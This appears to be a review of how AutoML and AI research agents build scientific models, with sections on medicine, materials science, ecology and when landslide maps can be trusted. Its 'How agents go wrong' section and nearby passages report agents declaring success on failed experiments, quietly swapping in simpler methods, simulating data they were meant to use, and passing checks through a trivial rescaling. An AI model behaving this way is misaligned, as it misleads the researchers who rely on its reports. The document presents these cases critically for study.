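Engineers who plan to store carbon dioxide (CO₂) underground simulate how the gas spreads and how the pressure changes. Because the simulations are slow, they often train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator. Liu and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSURROGATE*, present a system that can build a surrogate from a one-sentence request. It has four agents:

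- The data analysis agent checks the simulation data and describes them in physical terms, such as the grid and the number of time steps.
- The model selection agent picks a network from a "model zoo" of eight published designs and checks that it fits in memory.
- The training agent tunes the network with Optuna, an ordinary AutoML tool, then trains it and responds to failures.
- The reporter agent records the decisions and results.

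If training is stable but the score is too low, the training agent trains the network for longer. If the calculation breaks down numerically, the agent restarts training with a lower cap on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. If that does not help, it switches to another network. When it runs out of attempts, it returns the best model so far.

Liu and Wang tested the system on 1,000 simulations of an invented storage site, holding out 200 as a test set. The surrogates had to predict pressure and saturation (the share of the pore space that CO₂ fills) in 128,000 cells at 31 time steps.

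| Method | Pressure: R² | Saturation: R² |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSurrogate, one run | 0.9959 | 0.9532 |
| AutoSurrogate, best of three runs | 0.9976 | 0.9532 |
| Best of the eight networks with fixed settings | 0.9972 | 0.9359 |
| Hyperopt | 0.9922 | 0.8848 |
| Optuna | 0.9804 | 0.8915 |
| Random search | 0.9820 | 0.7593 |

The last three rows show classic AutoML methods that searched the same zoo. On both quantities, all three fell below the best network with fixed settings, and between 25% and 53% of their trials failed numerically.

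The eight networks that Liu and Wang call "hand-tuned" all used the same fixed settings, and nobody searched for better ones. Liu and Wang still treat these networks as a strong upper bound on what people could build. AutoSurrogate's final learning rates were 41 and 70 times higher than the fixed one. Its winning network for saturation was a plain U-Net, which scored 0.9273 with the fixed settings and 0.9532 after tuning. A person who tuned the U-Net might have reached the same score.

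AutoSurrogate's lead over classic AutoML is larger, but the cause is unclear. In the run that Liu and Wang describe in detail, the agents used 30 trials on two networks for saturation, while the AutoML methods spread 120 trials over eight. Narrowing the choice probably helped. But AutoSurrogate could also tune how much weight training gives to the edge of the CO₂ plume, which isn't listed among the settings the AutoML methods could change.

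The self-correction had mixed results. For saturation, the agent first chose a residual U-Net, which scored 0.9479, just below the user's minimum of 0.95. More training did not help, so the agent switched to the plain U-Net and met the target. It based this decision on the test score, so the 200 test simulations became validation data. The resulting bias is probably small because the agent made so few decisions this way, but it matters for pressure, where the best of three runs led by only 0.0004.

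In another run, the agent tried six networks over ten rounds to improve its pressure model, but returned the first model it had trained. It could not get a recurrent U-Net to train stably, although that network had reached 0.9972 with the fixed settings.

Most of the knowledge about underground flow came from people. Human researchers designed the eight networks, and Wang co-wrote the paper cited for the winning U-Net. Each network came with a written description of the problems it suits. Liu and Wang gave the system a training objective that rewards finding the edge of the plume. The agents mostly did the work of a machine-learning expert. The test sites had the same geological statistics as the training sites, so we do not know how well the surrogates would work at a different kind of site.

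### A recipe for finding equations

Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMODEL*, give agents more freedom. Their automodel is a set of written instructions for general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with four phases:

1. **Setup.** The researcher and the agent agree on the allowed changes, the score and the final test.
2. **Baseline.** The agent fits an existing or simple model and checks that the scoring works.
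3. **Iterate.** Several agents try different changes in parallel. A coordinating agent rescores the best candidates and sets new directions.
4. **Finalise.** The chosen model goes through the final test.

In one of five case studies, Desmond used it to find a formula for how common galaxies of each mass are. The score was the description length, which is the amount of information needed to state both the formula and the data:

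$$\text{DL} = -\ln \mathcal{L} + C_{\theta} + C_f$$

The first term measures how badly the formula fits, $C_{\theta}$ penalises fitted parameters, and $C_f$ penalises the length of the formula and the variety of its operators. A shorter description is better. The search produced

$$\phi = x^{a}\left(b + k^{x^{m}} + p\,q^{x}\right)^{s}$$

where $\phi$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and mass range, $x$ is the mass in billions of suns and the other letters are fitted numbers. The new formula has 19 operators, while the best earlier one, by Bernardi and colleagues, has 23. On two versions of the same survey data, its description length was shorter by 36.5 and 15.7 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

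Virgolin and colleagues used the published fit of the older formula. Refitting it would cut the larger lead by 14 nats, to 22.5. Description length approximates the negative logarithm of the evidence for a formula, so even the smaller lead, 15.7 nats, favours the new formula by several million to one. These odds assume that random counting error is the only error in the data. The two versions also cover the same survey, so leads on both are weaker evidence than leads on two independent surveys would be.

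The second example is a computer model of the heart and circulation. Bergantin, one of the team, asked agents to improve its equations using six heart-chamber volumes from each of four patients with heart failure. The best change made muscle activation depend on how much the heart tissue is stretched. It cut the average error from 4.4% to 3.1% for the three patients used in the search, and the error for the fourth from 5.21% to 4.84%.

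In that last test, the new equation stayed fixed, but the team refitted 14 other parameters to the fourth patient's six volumes. With more parameters than measurements, a small improvement is weak evidence that the new equation is right. Virgolin and colleagues themselves call the advantage modest.

An earlier proposal in the same project had passed an automatic check, but a researcher who inspected the code found that its "new" coefficient only rescaled an existing parameter. The team then let the model adjust that kind of parameter in every later comparison, so that agents could not gain by rediscovering the rescaling.

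The table shows what the scientists supplied in the two cases.

| | Galaxy masses | Heart model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Description length | Average error for six chamber volumes |
| Limits on the search | A fixed set of mathematical operators | Patients must share any new coefficient, and one value of it must restore the original equations |
| Physical checks | Never negative, falls as mass rises, and total stellar mass stays below the matter available | The simulation must settle and give valid volumes |
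| Final test | The formula must win on both versions of the data and pass the physical checks | One patient left out of the search |

The agents proposed the equations, but a description length or a limit on the mass of all stars is the kind of knowledge a domain expert brings.

### Teams that remember their failures

During a long search, agents can repeat failed ideas or mistake a lucky result for progress. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tries to prevent both with a team of nine agents that share a record of every experiment. Three propose changes and six test them. The agents criticise proposals before testing them and keep a list of dead ends. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, they repeat the experiment with a different random seed before accepting it.

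On 24 biomedical modelling tasks, the team's models ranked above an average of 74.4% of the human entries on public leaderboards. Autoresearch, a single agent with the same language model and computing budget, averaged 66.1%. The standard errors are 6.2 and 7.4 points, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a method could transfer to new data. The agents started from a human-designed method and improved its predictions of how mutations affect one protein's binding, raising the rank correlation from 0.747 to 0.840. The improved method, unchanged, then raised the average correlation across 217 protein datasets from 0.657 to 0.700. The second gain is about half as large in relative terms, but it is better evidence because the agents had not tuned the method to most of those datasets. Landslide researchers could run the same kind of test by developing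 a method in one district and then applying it unchanged to others.

### How agents go wrong

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, asked agents to carry out four machine-learning research projects from idea to paper. Three of the projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference for research whose first authors are AI systems.

The agents often drifted from the plan. In one project, they had to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, and the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, familiar one. The program then ran, but it no longer tested the idea. Agents also used outdated software despite instructions not to, forgot earlier decisions, and declared success when an experiment had obviously failed. Trehan and Chopra had to edit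 the successful paper to tone down its claims.

A similar problem appeared in the ERA study, where experts checked whether the COVID-19 programs followed the ideas in their prompts. Most did, but one that was supposed to use wastewater data made mock requests to a data service, and another simulated the outside data it needed. A forecast can score reasonably well without the data it was meant to rely on, so the experts could not have found this from the scores alone.

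Agents can also overfit the evaluator, meaning the data, metric and checks that score their candidates. In automodel's study of car tyres, a new formula had 17.8% less error than the standard one on validation data but only 6.3% less on the final test. The test used a heavier load than the data used in the search, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. In its traffic study, agents added corrections to five standard models. On later data, the corrections improved four of the models but made the fifth 2.3% worse. The researchers found both problems only because they had set aside data for a final test beforehand.

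### Do newer language models do better?

Trehan and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. ERA's main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Aygün and colleagues later compared several models on flu forecasting. Lower scores are better:

| Language model | Best of many separate attempts | With ERA's search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
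| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

With ERA's search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was 22% lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so a better language model clearly helps. Pro is also a larger type of model, so the gain does not come only from its being newer. The search helped most of the models, though the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is within the normal variation between runs. All of these are validation scores, so they show that newer models are better at improving a score, but not whether they would notice that the score is wrong.

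The automodel studies used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Desmond also ran the galaxy search three more times with the same agent and data, but told it only to improve the model. Each time, the agent declared the task complete after 40 to 65 minutes, with more than half of its token budget unused. Only one of the three runs found a physically acceptable formula that beat the older one on both datasets, and its improvement was much smaller than automodel's. A much newer model therefore still stopped too early, but written instructions largely fixed this. Three runs on one problem are too few to say how general this is.

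### Why the evaluator matters more with agents

Aygün and colleagues say that inventing a good score for a new scientific problem takes considerable domain expertise and creativity, and that users have to keep revising it. The need for a good evaluator grows with the agent's freedom. A classic AutoML system can exploit a leak only if somebody put the leaking column in the table. An agent given the satellite images taken after the Norwegian storm could create the leak itself by calculating vegetation loss.

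An agent might instead recognise that nobody has those images before a storm. Language models can explain what data leakage is, and they can be prompted to look for it. For ordinary data-science contests, one of ERA's prompts included the advice to "investigate the data for potential leaks", apparently as a way to win. In science, exploiting a leak would make the result meaningless.

People caught one such leak in the ERA study, where the task was to combine cell data from different laboratories. They excluded a published method because it trained on the same cell-type labels that the metric used as correct answers.

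A model can also score well with the wrong mechanism. Aygün and colleagues describe a study in which the same search method modelled nerve cells in a simulated zebrafish. At first, it found models that predicted well by using statistical shortcuts. After researchers supplied a wiring diagram of the cells, it recovered the mechanisms that drove the circuit. The researchers could check this because they knew how the simulation worked, but geologists rarely have such knowledge of the systems they model.

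Sometimes the evaluator measures the wrong thing. In automodel's farming study, agents looked for formulas that relate wheat yield to nitrogen fertiliser, and the ones they found had much smaller errors than two standard formulas. But the agents fitted these formulas to a neural network's predictions, not to measured yields, so the small errors only show that the formulas imitate the network well. Virgolin and colleagues openly state their assumption that the predictions can stand in for measured yields. A farmer would still need field trials before changing how much fertiliser to use.

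### Which expert tasks agents can do now

The following ratings are a judgement based on these studies, and better models may already have made some of them out of date.

| Task | Can agents do it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and tune a model | Yes | AutoSurrogate's tuned U-Net |
| Combine published methods | Yes | ERA's hybrid COVID-19 forecast |
| Propose new equations | Yes, if the score is sound | The galaxy formula |
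| Follow a research plan to the end | Not reliably without detailed instructions | Three failed projects, and galaxy searches that stopped early |
| Notice that a good score is empty | Not reliably | The duplicate heart coefficient and the simulated outside data |
| Judge whether the labels are right | Largely untested | People supplied finished datasets |
| Choose the score and the final test | They can help, but people decided | automodel's setup phase |

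Agents now do most of the machine-learning expert's work and some of the domain expert's, mainly the part that relies on knowledge published in papers. Knowledge of a particular place or dataset is harder for them to get. A language model may be able to report that mappers miss old landslides under forest, but not which slopes in one Croatian valley have hidden landslides.

These studies also do not compare agents with domain experts on equal terms. The closest comparisons are with the COVID-19 teams and the public leaderboards, and in both cases someone else had already chosen the question and how to score the answers.

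Researchers could also run a smaller test by giving an agent Norway's crowd-sourced landslide database and asking for a susceptibility map, without warning it about the data. A good domain expert would notice how many of the recorded landslides are close to roads and ask why. If the agent trained a model without raising the problem, a high score would not make its map trustworthy.

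## Is the trade-off different in medicine, materials science and ecology?

Automation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in medicine, where simple statistical models are hard to beat. Medicine also has many tests on data from other places, which the five geoscience comparisons mostly lacked. In materials science, networks that people designed for atoms perform best when data are plentiful. Ecology resembles landslide mapping in that a model can score well even if its inputs don't make sense.

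### Image classifiers built by doctors

In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues tested whether doctors could build image classifiers without a machine-learning expert. According to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*, two physicians with no deep-learning experience spent ten hours studying the basics. They then gave five public datasets to a tool that automatically searches for a neural network. The datasets contained retinal photographs, retinal scans, skin lesions, and chest X-rays of children and adults.

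The models' sensitivity (the medical term for recall) ranged from 73% to 97% on yes-or-no tasks and from 38% to 100% on tasks with several possible diagnoses. On outside images, the best result was a sensitivity of 49%, and only 52% of the model's positive predictions were correct. Faes and colleagues could not test every model on outside data, and warned that their results might be too optimistic. They used published scores to compare their models with conventional ones, as the slope-stability study did.

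Later code-free projects had mixed results on outside data. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a model to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which no eye doctor can do. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on held-back images to 78.6% on images from another clinic. Almost all of the drop came from eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina. The model was 69.4% accurate on those eyes and 85.4% accurate on healthy ones. An eye doctor would think to check diseased eyes separately.

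By contrast, a bowel polyp classifier in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* (2022) was about as accurate on outside images (73.0% to 80.2%) as on held-out ones (75.3%).

### Predicting risk from patient records

For tables of patient records, the usual expert baseline is logistic regression, often with inputs that doctors chose. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. TabPFN and CatBoost did best overall, with AutoGluon close behind. On one dataset TabPFN had an AUC of 0.887, against 0.831 for logistic regression, but on another logistic regression was within 0.001 of the best model.

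A good AUC did not always mean a useful model. In a third dataset, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.846, but at the cut-off used it identified fewer than 8% of the patients who had the outcome. A lower cut-off would identify more of them but also raise more false alarms, and a doctor has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared the foundation model TabPFN-2.5 with 12 established methods on 12 clinical tasks. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. The comparison favours the established methods, because Shaktah and colleagues picked the best of the 12 after seeing the scores, and the top score is partly luck. Still, the results show little sign of a large advantage for TabPFN, despite its high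 rank on general benchmarks. Newer versions may do better.

Three other studies tested automated models on patients outside the original group: *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, *An interpretable AutoML-based prediction model for enteral nutrition intolerance* and *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*.

| What the model predicts | Software | AUC, held-back patients | AUC, outside patients |
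|---|---|---|---|
| A form of asthma | TabPFN | 0.964 | 0.858 |
| Trouble with tube feeding in severe tuberculosis | AutoML | 0.910 | 0.880 |
| Brain bleeding after stroke treatment | TabPFN | 0.948 | 0.955 |

These changes are much smaller than the fall from 0.90 to 0.57 when the Norwegian landslide team held out large blocks of land. One plausible reason is that patients at different hospitals share the same biology, while the rock may differ from one valley to the next. But three published successes are a small sample, probably biased towards good results. A 2026 review of AutoML for diabetes risk, *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, found that few studies tested their models on outside data.

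The brain-bleeding study also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. TabPFN scored 0.955 on outside patients, far above the 0.66 to 0.76 of three published clinical scoring systems. But logistic regression fitted to the same data reached 0.949, so nearly all of the gain came from the new data and inputs rather than the foundation model.

Some baselines are even weaker. In *Construction and validation of a predictive model for postoperative stent occlusion*, AutoML beat a logistic regression that labelled every patient as positive. The regression could rank patients to some extent, with an AUC of 0.748, but its cut-off made it useless for classifying them.

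### When the ranking is right and the risks are wrong

Doctors often need to know each patient's risk as well as how patients rank by risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Calibration is hard to measure on real patients because nobody knows their true risk.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risk he had set. In an analysis registered in advance, he compared three foundation models with a penalised logistic regression, which stays stable when few patients have the outcome. TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error was equivalent to the regression's in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and lower in the other four, which had only 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%. In 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the foundation models were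 clearly better than the regression in 25–38% and clearly worse in none.

Developers' default settings also affected calibration. By default, the foundation model TabICLv2 uses a setting that makes its predictions slightly more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 10% outcome rate, at most 13% of its runs were well calibrated with the setting on, compared with 62% to 71% with it off. A user who checked only AUC would not notice the difference, because the setting barely affects how the model ranks patients.

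No method coped when the outcome was more common in the new population. In real sepsis data, its rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, and every model's predicted risks were much too low. Logistic recalibration can correct this using local patients:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model's risk, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the corrected risk, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the local data. A rise from 4.9% to 19% corresponds to an $a$ of about 1.5 if $b$ is 1. This correction would raise a patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 33% without changing the AUC.

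With 500 local patients, this correction cut the average error in the sepsis data from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. In the simulations, correcting with only 100 patients usually made calibration worse. A landslide model moved to a district with fewer landslides would have the same problem, but enough local landslides are usually much harder to find than 500 local patients.

### A complete protocol can still be wrong

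AI agents can also plan medical studies. Observational studies look for causes in records of what happened to people, without assigning treatments at random. The STROBE checklist lists what a report on such a study should contain. Its purpose is to check that readers can understand and use the article, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STROBE reporting checklist*.

Bo, Li and colleagues (*Agentic T-STROBE*, 2026) turned the checklist into requirements that an AI system must meet while planning a study. They then scored how complete the methods were, as a percentage of the maximum score.

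| Source of the methods | Average completeness |
|---|---|
| Agent system with the requirements built in | 98.3% |
| 300 published studies | 68.3% |
| People working with AI without the requirements | 63.1% |

The system averaged between 97.2% and 99.4% with four language models, so the requirements seem to matter more than the choice of model. This is useful because missing details make a study hard to check or repeat. But the system was built to satisfy the kind of checklist used to score it, so a high score is not very surprising. The comparison is also between plans and finished papers, whose authors had word limits and had to describe what they actually did.

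A complete plan can also be wrong. Suppose an agent plans a study of whether a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, and adjusts for each patient's blood pressure during treatment. The drug works by lowering blood pressure, so this adjustment would hide much of its benefit. A physician or statistician should spot the mistake, but the plan could still get full marks if it were scored only on whether it lists its adjustments.

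Even sensible plans can differ a great deal. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an agent listed 138 to 266 options for each published study, across 10 to 28 decisions. Two complete protocols could differ in their choices and lead to different conclusions. In the same project, one agent labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and a reviewing agent caught the mistake before people checked the work.

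In observational causal studies, the true effect is usually unknown, so researchers cannot use a test score to decide which plan is right. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a Netflix system that instead combines checks of each step with human review. Bo and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not replace scientific judgement.

### Materials science

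Materials scientists try to predict properties such as strength from a material's composition and crystal structure. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues published Matbench, a set of 13 such tasks, together with an AutoML system called Automatminer. Automatminer calculated many descriptors of each material, such as the average size of its atoms, kept the useful ones and used TPOT to search for a model. Scientists had designed the descriptors, and the system automated the choice among them.

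Automatminer did best on 8 of the 13 tasks. The main alternatives were graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms connected to their neighbours. These networks tended to do better on tasks with about 10,000 or more examples.

Other methods have since overtaken it. The Materials Project's leaderboard lists 28 algorithms. MODNet, a neural network that selects from similar hand-designed descriptors, leads on the two smallest tasks, with 312 and 636 examples. But MegNet, a graph network, leads on a task with only 1,265 examples, so the amount of data does not fully determine which approach performs best.

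Errors in a shared benchmark can also affect the studies that use it. The Materials Project warns that Matbench's AUC scores are wrong because the scoring program first rounded each predicted probability to yes or no, which understates the performance of models that supplied probabilities. Li and Gao (2026) add in *AutoMatBench* that Matbench does not show how models perform on materials unlike those in its data. Randomly splitting a landslide map has the same limitation.

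For finding new materials, the Materials Project now recommends a newer benchmark, Matbench Discovery. Models must predict which hypothetical crystals are stable, and the correct answers come from density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. The benchmark's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* gives an F1 score of 0.569 for M3GNet (2022) and 0.829 for GNoME (2024). The current leader, a version of DPA-4.1 dated 31 October 2026, has an F1 score of 0.935.

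NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* presents PET-OAM-XL as a leading model. It belongs to a family of networks that researchers designed for simulating atoms, and it learned from DFT calculations on millions of materials. Networks in this family use data to learn that rotating a crystal does not change its energy, a rule that many earlier designs had built in. Expert-designed structure therefore still performs best here, though people may need to build in less physics than before.

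### Ecology

A species distribution model uses the places where people have recorded a species to predict where it can live. Climate databases offer many ready-made map layers as inputs. Software can pick the layers that raise the model's score most, or an ecologist can pick layers showing the conditions that limit the species, such as winter frost for a plant that freezes easily.

Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi showed in *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018) that the usual scores are a poor guide to choosing a model's input data. They modelled about 500 European species twice, once with real climate and terrain data and once with digitised paintings laid over the map. Most of the painting models counted as good by the usual standards, and some scored higher than the models with real data.

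This can happen because colours often change gradually across a painting, so a flexible model can use them as a rough guide to location. Tests in distant areas were better at identifying the meaningless models but missed some.

The study did not test automatic selection directly, but a search that ranks inputs by score would sometimes have chosen a painting over climate data, which no ecologist would do. However, Fourcade and colleagues also complained that ecologists often use a standard set of climate layers without asking whether they suit the species, so leaving the choice to a person does not guarantee that expert judgement goes into it.

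### Why the fields differ

Four factors seem to explain most of the differences. The ratings below are a judgement, and they vary within each field.

| Field | Cheapest good outside test | Standard data | Known physics | Typical cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Records from another hospital | Some | Rarely gives a patient's risk | A wrong treatment |
| Materials science | A DFT calculation | Plenty | Can be calculated | A wasted calculation or experiment |
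| Ecology | A field survey in a new area | Some, unevenly sampled | Little | Protecting the wrong place |
| Geoscience | A borehole, or waiting for the next storm | Little | Known, but key measurements are missing | A dry well or a missed hazard |

The trade-off probably depends most on how easily a field can test predictions independently of the model. A materials scientist can let a model propose thousands of crystals, check the best ones with density functional theory (DFT) and discard the failures. DFT is an approximation, and a stable crystal may still be impossible to make, but the check catches many bad predictions before any laboratory work. A landslide researcher, by contrast, may have to wait years for a storm that tests the model's map of likely landslides.

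Standard data make weak baselines easier to spot. NCCR MARVEL notes that Matbench Discovery tests every model on the same data under the same rules, which rarely happens in Earth observation.

Known physics helps only when the necessary measurements exist. The positions of the atoms in a crystal are enough to calculate its energy, but the soil and water data needed to model a slope are often missing.

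A small loss of precision matters more when errors have serious consequences. A laboratory loses some time if 7% of the crystals a model recommends turn out to be unstable, but if a landslide map misses 7% of the slopes that later fail, people living below some of them may be in danger.

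## When can an automated model be trusted, and who should check it?

Automation makes sense when the hours it saves are worth more than the extra errors it causes. As a formula, automate if

$$h v > \Delta m\, c_m + \Delta f\, c_f$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours saved, after subtracting the time spent setting up the software and checking its output, and $v$ is the value of an hour. For a landslide map, $\Delta m$ is the expected number of extra slopes the automated model misses compared with an expert-guided one, and $c_m$ is the average cost of missing one. Similarly, $\Delta f$ is the expected number of extra false alarms, and $c_f$ is the average cost of one.

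The table gives three invented cases. Each assumes that an hour is worth $100 and that the automated and expert-guided models differ only in the errors listed.

| Use | Hours saved | Value of hours | Extra errors | Cost of errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for planning decisions | 200 | $20,000 | 5 missed slopes at $10,000 | $50,000 | –$30,000 |
| List of slopes to survey first | 200 | $20,000 | 5 wasted visits at $500 | $2,500 | +$17,500 |
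| Map for planning decisions, with 80 hours of expert review | 120 | $12,000 | 1 missed slope at $10,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |

The software saves the same amount of work in the first two cases, but automation is worthwhile only in the second, where mistakes do little harm. In the third, a geologist spends 80 of the saved hours on review and catches four of the five missed slopes, which is just enough to make automation worthwhile. If the automated model misses fewer slopes than the expert-guided one, automation improves accuracy as well as saving work.

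### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows $\Delta m$ exactly. Suppose that 250 slopes will fail while the planning map is in use. Missing five more of them would lower recall from 90% to 88%. If the district measures these recalls by testing each model on a separate set of 200 failed slopes, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 fewer missed slopes to about 20 more. Testing both models on the same slopes would narrow the range, because the models share many errors, but a single district may not have 200 recorded landslides to set aside for testing.

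The example also counts only damage to property. If one missed slope in 100 kills someone, and the district values preventing a death at $10 million, each missed slope costs another $100,000, ten times the property damage. People disagree about such values, and many reject the idea of weighing deaths against staff hours.

The harm done when a model misses an event also depends on what other protection people have. Nobody died in the storm Hans in Norway. Rüther and colleagues attribute this partly to early warnings and the evacuation of about 4,600 people, and partly to luck.

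Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses that go to different people. The planning office keeps the $20,000, while the families below the missed slopes lose their houses. A positive total is a poor reason to automate if the people at risk get none of the benefit and had no say in the decision.

### Seven conditions for trust

An estimate of the extra errors is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The table below lists conditions that make it reasonable to rely on a model. The entries in its last two columns are judgements.

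| Condition | Can software check it? | Who has to verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model only in conditions like those in its training data | Partly, by flagging unfamiliar feature values | A domain expert, who knows what the features leave out |
| An independent test resembles the intended use | It can run the test but not choose it | A domain expert and the people who will use the model |
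| Predicted risks match how often the event happens | Yes, with enough recorded events | A statistician or machine-learning expert |
| Predictions make physical sense | Only for rules that someone has written down | A domain expert |
| The model beats a simple alternative | Yes | A domain expert picks the alternative, and anyone with the data can rerun it |
| A record lists the choices people and software made | Yes for its own steps, no for earlier ones | An outside reviewer |
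| Someone monitors the model and has a fallback | It can raise an alarm | The organisation that relies on the model |

Software can do much of the checking for most of these conditions, but a person usually has to decide what counts as passing. For example, only a geologist would know that an area-of-applicability map does not account for one valley's unusually deep soil.

A very high score should make a reviewer more suspicious. Many recent landslide studies report almost perfect accuracy, which Rüther and colleagues think is almost certainly due to overfitting. They add that most recent studies of shallow landslides use random cross-validation or none, and that few check whether the model's errors cluster in space. Software can easily run this check, and clustered errors suggest the model has missed something about the terrain.

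Even when a model's probabilities are well calibrated, conclusions that depend on other information can still be uncertain. In their open letter on AI, Zaccagnino and colleagues give the example of software that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in a recording. A confident detection doesn't guarantee an accurate earthquake location, because the location also depends on where the instruments are and how fast waves travel through the rock. Likewise, a landslide model may give well-calibrated probabilities that a slope will fail while the risk to a house remains very uncertain.

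The same letter recommends checking such software by comparing its picks between stations and with human-reviewed earthquake catalogues, and by looking at the raw recordings. This includes recordings where the software found nothing, because a reviewer who looks only at detections can find false alarms but not missed earthquakes.

A landslide team could use slope angle alone or the existing expert-made map as the simple alternative to a complex model. If the complex model does no better, Zaccagnino and colleagues favour the simpler one. They also ask that research using AI record model versions, settings, prompts and processing steps. As with study protocols, a complete record can still describe bad choices.

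### From a first screening to a building ban

A district with few landslide records of its own might use AutoML and data from neighbouring valleys to make a susceptibility map. How much checking the map needs depends on what the district uses it for.

| Use of the map | What can go wrong | What the district needs first | Expert sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which slopes to survey first | Geologists visit slopes in a poor order | A comparison with slope angle alone | Not needed, if they will visit every slope |
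| Decide who must pay for a site investigation before building | Owners pay needlessly, or nobody investigates a dangerous site | A test on held-out districts and calibrated risks | Needed for the areas that the map exempts |
| Close a road in heavy rain | Drivers lose time, or a landslide hits traffic | A rainfall forecast, tested thresholds and a fallback | Needed for the thresholds, before the storm |
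| Ban building | Owners lose much of their land's value, or houses go up in a landslide's path | All seven conditions and a visit to the site | Needed for each area |

In this report's judgement, sign-off becomes necessary once the map allows someone to skip a check that a person would otherwise make. That can happen earlier than the district expects. If the map ranks 2,000 slopes and the budget covers only the top 1,000, the district has in practice treated the other 1,000 as safe.

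A geologist can test the model's ranking by visiting a random sample of the 1,000 low-ranked slopes. If she visits 60 and finds none that are dangerous, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 50 of the 1,000 are dangerous. To lower that limit to ten, she would have to visit about 260 and find no dangerous ones. Both figures assume that she recognises every dangerous slope she visits.

A building ban has to account for how far landslides travel as well as where they start, because a house at the foot of a slope is in danger from soil that starts moving far above it. Even a better susceptibility map would show only where landslides may start, so Norway's national map also models how far each one would travel. An AutoML search trained on starting points would not add this step, and the omission would not show up in its AUC.

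The expert who signs should be able to explain why the boundary runs where it does, because landowners will ask. "The model ranked this plot in the top class" is a weak answer if the plot ranked there mainly because it is near a road with many reported landslides.

### Does human review work?

People who review automated output often accept its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, which it defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that supposedly came from an AI system. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

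Experience helps people check a model's output, but not enough to make their checks reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, in order to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

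| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers invented the suggestions and deliberately built up trust first. But if the geologist in the earlier example caught only 45.5% of the map's errors, about 2.7 of the five missed slopes would remain after her review, at a cost of about $27,000. The time saved would be worth only $12,000 after accounting for the review, so automation would lose money.

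*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found a smaller effect. The pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw AI advice and could revise their answers. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

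The 7% is not comparable with the mammogram figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. The study also shows that asking experts for their own answer first does not fully protect them from wrong advice. But doing so records where they changed their answers, so a district could send a second geologist to those slopes.

Other evidence suggests that experts are less easily misled when doing realistic tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested domain experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly.

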